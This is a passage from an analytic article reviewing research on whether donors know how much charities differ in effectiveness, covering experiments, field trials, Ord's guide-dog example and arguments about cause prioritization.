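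Giving changed less, and the ratio alone made a clear difference only when people had just two options (everything or a fixed split in one case, paying or not paying in the other). When people could divide $100 freely and were told only the ratio, a ratio of 100 raised donations to the better charity by about $5 in one experiment and $2 in another, and lowered them by $4 in the third.

### What the article left out

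The main article describes Study 5 in detail but gives the other experiments only one sentence, which mentions "mixed evidence" on charities that work on completely different causes and are harder to compare. That description fits the arthritis and cancer experiment well, but not the single-charity experiment, which had no second cause, or at least one of the experiments where donors divided money freely, which used only charities that save children's lives.

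The researchers preregistered four of the five supplementary experiments, meaning they recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The article mentions no preregistration for Study 5, the one experiment on giving that most readers will see, so that study is less protected against chance findings than most of the supplementary ones.

The researchers published every result, and the supplement includes the experiment with the largest effect as well as the failures, so it would be unfair to say they hid them. They conclude only that information made people donate more effectively "in a donation task", and they call for more research. But the six experiments together support a weaker conclusion than Study 5 does alone.

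### Why knowing may not be enough

The companion paper, *The many obstacles to effective giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020), distinguishes false beliefs from preferences as causes of ineffective giving. In six tasks, 404 MTurk workers chose between a more and a less effective option. Half first read a correction of a common misconception. Within each half, some said where they would donate and others said which option they thought was more effective. If false beliefs cause ineffective giving, the correction should improve people's choices. If preferences cause it, people should identify the more effective option more often than they choose to donate to it.

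The table shows the mean answers on a scale from 1 (definitely the less effective option) to 7 (definitely the more effective one).

| Task | Donation, no correction | Donation, corrected | Belief, no correction | Belief, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High overhead but more effective | 2.03 | 4.80 | 2.31 | 5.65 |
| Foreign rather than local charity | 2.33 | 3.88 | 4.33 | 5.66 |
| Recurring problem rather than disaster | 2.75 | 5.38 | 3.90 | 5.81 |
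| Risky but better on average | 2.23 | 4.07 | 2.84 | 5.12 |
| Everything to one charity rather than splitting | 3.22 | 4.83 | 4.23 | 5.75 |
| Many victims rather than one identified victim | 3.91 | 5.17 | 5.97 | 6.07 |

Misinformation and preference both influenced donors' choices in every task, but in different proportions. The correction had the largest effect in the overhead and disaster tasks, where people were badly misinformed. Preference is clearest in the local charity task. Even after the correction, donors leaned slightly towards the local charity, while people asked about effectiveness leaned clearly towards the foreign one.

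Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow also asked people to choose any charity in the world for a hypothetical $1,000. In the larger of two experiments, none of the 141 people without further information picked one that experts considered highly effective. Of the 156 who read about GiveWell and got a link to its recommendations, 63 (40 percent) did. This is a far bigger change than the ratio alone produced in most of the supplementary experiments, perhaps because donors can act more directly on a list of names than on a ratio. But five researchers involved in effective altruism judged which charities counted as highly effective, so the result partly measures whether people followed a recommendation they had just read, and most did not. In the smaller experiment, about half of those who got the information and had to name the most effective charity still named one that the experts rated lower. People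 may find it easier to accept a general fact about charities than to accept that their own favorite is not among the best.

The 181 effective altruists in the same paper mostly chose the effective option with or without help, and 34 of 40 named a highly effective charity when they had no information. These results show that people can give effectively, but not that learning a fact about charities led them to, since people who already care about effectiveness are more likely to join the movement.

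Many donors don't think effectiveness should decide which charity they support. In *Impediments to effective altruism* (Berman, Barasch and colleagues, 2018), participants rated how much different choices are a matter of personal taste. They rated choosing a charity about the same as choosing a restaurant, and much higher than choosing an investment or a medical treatment. In another experiment, 401 people imagined spending $250 on one of 18 options, each with an expert rating from 70 to 100. The researchers called the options charities for some participants and stocks for others, but kept the names the same. The top-rated option was the choice of 50.3 percent of the investors but only 32.2 percent of the donors.

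With these ratings, the misconception could still affect people's choices, because a charity rated 100 looks at most 1.4 times as good as one rated 70, which is about the gap that lay people already assume. When Berman and colleagues widened the range to 0–100 in a further experiment, more people chose the best option, though donors still did so less often than investors. People also relied more on the ratings when they imagined allocating research money as president of a medical center. This suggests that people can use such information but feel freer to ignore it when the money is their own.

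The evidence on splitting points more towards error. Chan and Feldman repeated experiments that Baron and Szymanska had published in 2011. In one, Charity A could save a life for $10,000 and Charity B for $12,500, and both helped the same kind of people. Participants gave an average of 19 percent of their money to B, although every dollar did more good at A. In another, when asked which division was right or felt best, they gave something to the less efficient charity in 32 percent of answers. When asked which division was most efficient or did the most good, they did so in 28 percent. Most people who split therefore seem to think that splitting is efficient. But the same people answered all these questions, and some may have repeated their earlier answers. Careless answers also inflate the effect, because the correct answer is at the end of the scale, so every error counts as splitting.

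A comparison with the supplementary experiments suggests that the cause matters to donors. Chan and Feldman's participants gave 81 percent to the better of two otherwise identical charities when it was only 1.25 times as effective. When the charities did different work, people gave the better one between 49 and 70 percent even when it was 100 times as effective, unless the researchers added a reminder or spelled out the consequences. The samples differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a donor who likes what a charity does may not care much how it compares with another.

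### Trials with real donors

Field trials are a harder test because donors give their own money and can ignore the message. In an American trial, researchers added evidence of a program's impact to a charity's fundraising letters. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* reports no overall effect on whether people gave or how much. Donors who had previously given $100 or more gave $12.98 more than the comparison group's average of $92.17. Smaller donors were 1.4 percentage points less likely to give, from a base of 27.5 percent. The two effects cancelled out, so the information may encourage some donors and put off others.

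The largest trials are in an unpublished draft, *The Impact of Impact Information on Donor Behavior*. An American relief charity sent Thanksgiving emails to 182,594 people in 2018 and 79,754 in 2019, and a random half of the recipients were told how much good a dollar would do. About 5.4 in every 1,000 people donated in 2018. The information raised this rate by an estimated 50 to 150 percent that year, but the draft calls the impact figures "unrealistic". With more realistic figures in 2019, the estimate ranged from an 80 percent fall to a 40 percent rise. In a large postal appeal by a Swiss charity, the information had a small effect at most.

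The contrast between the two years makes sense if donors already expect a lot for their money. People who think that $100 saves a life may find the true cost disappointing. Fundraisers who correct donors' beliefs about how much charities differ could then lose donations if they also correct beliefs about what it costs to save a life.

But these trials don't directly test the claim in the 2020 study, because they told donors about one charity's impact rather than how much charities differ. A review from the same project, *Previous experimental evidence (ours and others)*, calls the evidence "limited, mixed and overall indeterminate" and identifies only one earlier large field trial that is closely relevant to impact per dollar.

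A more recent paper, *Impacts of Effective Altruism on Donor Behaviour* (Berge, Berge and colleagues, 2026), tested a broader message in a preregistered online experiment. Participants received information about effective altruism and then made donation choices with real consequences. The message did not reduce support for advocacy organisations, as some critics of effective altruism might have feared it would. According to the registry entry, *Donor behaviour towards non-governmental organizations*, it increased support for organisations with an international focus, mainly among people who trusted charities less and cared less about treating everyone equally. This is encouraging because a preference for local charities was one of the hardest to shift in the companion paper, although an international charity isn't necessarily cost-effective.

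Another approach is to work with donors' preferences instead of correcting their beliefs. Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023) describes how Harvard psychologists invited people to split a donation between their favorite charity and one that experts recommend. This raised donations to the effective charities by 76 percent, and matching funds that grew with the effective charity's share added another 55 percent. Splitting does less good than giving everything to the best charity, but most donors would otherwise give that charity nothing.

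## How effective altruists use the finding

Effective altruists use the finding to argue that donors should think harder about where they give. Charities differ so much in cost-effectiveness that the choice of charity can matter more than the amount given. Donors don't know this, so they search too little for the best charities. Informing donors, or searching on their behalf, should therefore do a lot of good.

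The 2020 study supports the claim that donors don't know how much charities differ in effectiveness. It only partly supports the claim that informing donors helps, because the experiments had mixed results. The claim that charities differ greatly comes from other sources. Caviola and colleagues used expert opinion as the best available estimate of the true difference.

The study didn't measure how much donors research charities either. In *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (2021), Caviola, Schubert and Greene cite a survey of 3,000 American donors. Only 33 percent said they researched the charities they considered, and 9 percent said they gave based on evidence about relative effectiveness. Donors might behave this way because they think charities hardly differ in effectiveness or because they don't care about it.

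### Ord's moral argument

The argument's main source is Ord's 2013 essay, which is about health budgets rather than private donations. He imagines having $40,000 to fight blindness. The money could provide one guide dog in the United States or, by his figures, cure more than 2,000 people in Africa through operations for the eye disease trachoma, at under $20 each. If people have equal moral value, choosing the dog wastes about 99.95 percent of the good the money could have done. Ord concedes that few budgets allow this choice, so he adds an example from HIV and AIDS alone, using DCP2 estimates in which the best of five interventions is 1,400 times as cost-effective as the worst.

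He then argues that losses this large outweigh most other ethical concerns. It may be unfair to treat a million people in a fairly rich city and nobody in the poorer countryside, but not so unfair that it cancels 99 percent of the benefit. He says that people who disagree about ethics should still agree about this, because all plausible ethical theories give some weight to consequences. He also argues that doubts about DALYs hardly matter here, because different reasonable assumptions can change an estimate by a factor of two, while interventions differ by a factor of 100.

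Persad notes in *Cost-Effectiveness in Animal Health* that other ethicists have criticized the use of cost-effectiveness. A common objection is that health systems should also promote fairness and reduce disparities. Ord's reply is strong if the ratio is 100, but at a ratio of 3, the low end of Todd's estimate for interventions within a field, fairness or a doubtful disability weight could easily change the decision.

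Ord also points out that moving money can do almost as much good as adding it. If the best option does r times as much good per dollar as the current one, moving a dollar to it does (r − 1)/r as much good as giving it a new dollar, because the current option loses the dollar. That fraction is a third at a ratio of 1.5, 90 percent at 10 and 99 percent at 100. A fundraiser who shares the lay belief that the ratio is 1.5 should mostly look for new money, while one who thinks it is 10 should care almost as much about redirecting existing donations as about raising new ones.

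### How the number travels

In their 2021 review, Caviola and colleagues use the finding to argue that psychologists should study how effectively people give, not only how much. Donors who double their donation double their impact, but the researchers suggest that choosing a better charity could multiply it by ten, 100 or even 1,000. Schubert and Caviola make the same case in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (2024), a book about why people help ineffectively.

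The claim has become stronger since the 2020 survey. The median expert said 100, and three-quarters said 200 or less, but the review's abstract says the best charities are "hundreds of times" as effective as typical ones. "Typical" also suggests the median, while the survey asked about the "average". In the book, Schubert and Caviola attribute the 100 figure to "expert surveys" but cite only the one survey of 45 people. They add that donors who pick a charity at random could lose almost all of their potential impact. A random pick achieves the mean on average, so the loss would be 67 to 90 percent on Todd's estimate of 3 to 10 times.

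Organisations that promote effective giving repeat the finding to donors. Giving What We Can's *Giving to Ineffective Charities is Psychologically Tempting. Here's Why We Should Resist* (2021) summarises the review for a general audience. It includes the contrast between donors' estimate that the best charities are 1.5 times as effective as the average one and experts' estimate of 100 times, and the suggestion that a donor could have 1,000 times the impact. 80,000 Hours calculates in *The world's biggest problems*, part of its career guide, that if the best global health charities are 100 times as effective as charities for the poor in rich countries, giving them 10 percent of one's income does as much good as giving 1,000 percent to the others.

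Encouraging donors to defer to experts, as most people do about science, may be a better use of the finding than informing them of it. Schubert (2018) suggested this in a talk to effective altruists, reporting that hearing the ratio had barely changed how people divided $100. Donors can follow GiveWell's recommendations, for example, without knowing the ratio. Caviola and colleagues are more hopeful about information, because people who grasp the difference may persuade other donors, an effect that no experiment on individual donations would detect.

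### Guide dogs and eye operations

Ord's example has become the standard illustration of the argument, but the price of the eye operation keeps rising.

| Source | Guide dog | Eye operation | People helped for the price of one dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2013 | $40,000 | Under $20 (trachoma) | Over 2,000 |
| Caviola and colleagues, 2020 study | $50,000 | Under $50 (trachoma) | 1,000 |
| Caviola and colleagues, 2021 review | $50,000 | $100 (trachoma) | 500 |
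| Schubert and Caviola, 2024 book | Up to $50,000 | $1,000 (cataract) | 50 |

Trachoma is an infection that can turn the eyelids inward, so that the lashes scrape the eye at every blink. This is very painful and can eventually cause blindness. Ord's source gave a price of $7.14 per eye and a success rate of 77 percent, so successfully treating both eyes costs an average of 2 × $7.14 ÷ 0.77, or about $18.50.

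*Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), a post on an effective altruism forum, challenged this use of the figures. The operation mainly prevents blindness and doesn't cure it, and the 77 percent refers to the eyelid condition. The philosopher Peter Singer, who had used the example in a TED talk, replied that he had misspoken when he said "cure". Many patients might never have gone blind even without the operation. The post cites a rough GiveWell calculation that preventing one case of full blindness takes 6 to 20 successful operations, at $20 to $60 each. At the resulting cost of $120 to $1,200 per case, the $40,000 price of a guide dog would pay to prevent between 33 and 333 cases.

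A doctor specialising in infectious diseases, who disclosed that she was married to Ord, defended the example in the comments. She thought the true number was closer to two operations per case than ten and was comfortable with a figure of about $100. The post's author accepted much of this and added a correction. But the doctor acknowledged a lack of good data on how often the condition leads to blindness, and GiveWell had advised "extreme caution" about its own old estimates.

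The $1,000 figure in the 2024 book is for cataract surgery, which treats clouding of the eye's lens, a separate disease from trachoma. In May 2017 GiveWell estimated, very roughly, that this surgery could reverse a severe visual impairment for $1,000. Schubert and Caviola use the figure in a passage about trachoma and conclude that trachoma charities are far more effective than guide dog charities.

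Singer said his point would be just as strong if the money prevented 40 cases of blindness instead of 400. At any of these prices, the surgery helps far more people for the same money, and each of them benefits more, since being able to see is better than having a guide dog.

The guide dog example is still a poor illustration of the 2020 finding, because the study asked about poverty charities, and a guide dog charity in a rich country is not one. Todd proposed other comparisons in the same discussion. For example, GiveWell then estimated that preventing a death with malaria nets cost $7,500, while rich governments will often pay $1 million or more to save a citizen's life. This comparison avoids the problems with trachoma, but it is also between poor countries and rich ones.

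Some of the strongest objections come from outside the movement. Disability rights activists have protested against Singer in Germany, and a news article quoted in *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* reports that activists for the blind reject his view that money should go to preventing blindness instead of providing guide dogs. The article also accuses him of overlooking how much service dogs help people function in society. Singer answered that if blindness is no disadvantage, nobody needs guide dogs, and if it is one, preventing 400 cases is better than helping one person cope. This is a good reply about priorities, but several effective altruists in the discussion thought the objection was about respect, because the example asks a group that already faces discrimination to give something up.

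### Why ineffective charities survive

Effective altruists also have a theoretical reason to expect large differences in effectiveness between charities. Unlike shoppers, donors don't receive the goods or services they pay for, and few check what their donations achieve, so they put little pressure on charities that do little good.

Large differences between interventions don't prove that charities differ in effectiveness, because every charity could in principle adopt the best intervention. Schubert and Caviola argue that charities don't do this because donors put little pressure on them.

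The market argument explains how large differences between charities can last, but it doesn't show how large they are. If all the available interventions were about equally good, charities would differ little even if donors chose carelessly. The argument also applies less to global health than to most fields, because funders such as the Gates Foundation look for cost-effective programs and have already funded some of the best. If effective altruists persuaded enough donors to care about effectiveness, the differences should shrink.

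### From charities to causes

Caviola and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their study covered only global poverty, and they suggest studying beliefs about climate change, animal welfare and the differences between cause areas. Many effective altruists already apply the argument to cause prioritization, the comparison of whole cause areas to decide where money or work does the most good. Todd thinks the choice of cause matters more than the choice of intervention, and that causes often differ in effectiveness by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

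80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* bases this estimate on how important and how neglected a problem is. It assumes that returns to work on a problem are roughly logarithmic. If the total good done is S × ln(R), where S is the problem's scale and R is the amount already spent on it, an extra dollar does S/R of good. An extra dollar therefore does 10,000 times as much good on a problem that is 100 times as large and gets a hundredth of the money, if progress is equally easy. 80,000 Hours thinks this is too extreme and suggests acting as if the spread were about 1,000. In its view, moving from a typical social issue in a rich country to global poverty multiplies impact by 10 to 100, and moving from there to existential risks, such as human extinction, multiplies it by another 10 to 100.

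Some evidence supports the step to global poverty. In the datasets Todd collected for 80,000 Hours, health interventions in poor countries are 16 to 38 times as cost-effective as public health interventions in Britain, depending on whether one compares the best, the mean or the median. Another of his datasets measures the benefit in dollars per dollar spent on American social programs, and there education produces only four times as much benefit per dollar as criminal justice reform.

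No similar data exist for existential risk, and the case for working on it depends largely on the number of future people. The 80,000 Hours career guide notes that if humanity survives another 100 million years and each generation lasts a century, there will be a million future generations. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could then do more good than any health program. But nobody can observe whether a charity has prevented an extinction, and Todd points out that regression to the mean is strongest where estimates are least reliable.

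Comparing causes also requires value judgments. To compare two poverty charities by lives saved, people need only agree that the lives count equally, and they can settle most other disagreements with evidence. But two people who agree on all the facts about extinction may still disagree about whether it matters that future people never exist. Someone who thinks it doesn't matter has much less reason to accept the last factor of 10 to 100. Comparing health with factory farming depends on how much animals count. According to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the organisation's 2016 ranking put risks from artificial intelligence more than 1,000 times above health in poor countries, but readers could take a quiz and change the assumptions.

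### Other aims and exaggerated ratios

Many donors would say they never set out to save the most lives per dollar. Some philosophers reply that even if people are free not to give, those who do give should give effectively. In their 2021 review, Caviola and colleagues describe a case by Derek Parfit in which someone can save either one or both of a stranger's arms, and either choice requires the same great sacrifice. They needn't make the sacrifice, but if they do, it would be perverse to save only one arm. Theron Pummer applies the same reasoning to charity.

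But Parfit's rescuer has no reason to save only one arm, while a donor may choose a hospice out of gratitude because it cared for her mother. Effective altruists have to show that the extra good she could do elsewhere matters more than this gratitude, which is easier if another charity is 100 times as effective than if it is 3 times as effective.

Effective altruists also compare the best option with the worst, which exaggerates what donors can gain. Schubert and Caviola write that in DCP2 the most effective interventions, "such as distribution of bed nets", were 15,000 times as effective as the least effective. Bed nets ranked eighth in DCP2, at about 4,500 times the worst, and few donors would otherwise have supported the worst. The mean is a fairer comparison. Todd adds that donors who can rule out the worst half by common sense already do about twice as well as the mean, which halves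 what they can gain from research.

Todd concludes that people in general underrate the differences within a cause and that fans of effective altruism may overrate them. The median effective altruist in the 2020 study put the ratio at 50. If the true ratio is 3, that is too high by a factor of 17, while the lay answer of 1.5 is too low by a factor of 2. If the true ratio is 10, the effective altruists' answer is too high by a factor of 5 and the lay answer is too low by a factor of about 7. This comparison is a little unfair to the effective altruists, because the survey asked about the single best charity. For all interventions, including those that are hard to measure, Todd would defend a ratio of about 10 and perhaps as much as 100.

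Exaggeration can also reduce trust in the movement. In the discussion of *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs*, someone who had run a university group said that members felt misled by simple examples like the guide dog once they learned how uncertain the estimates were. Another participant said that the guide dog example had helped draw them to effective altruism, and that they had since given at least 10 percent.
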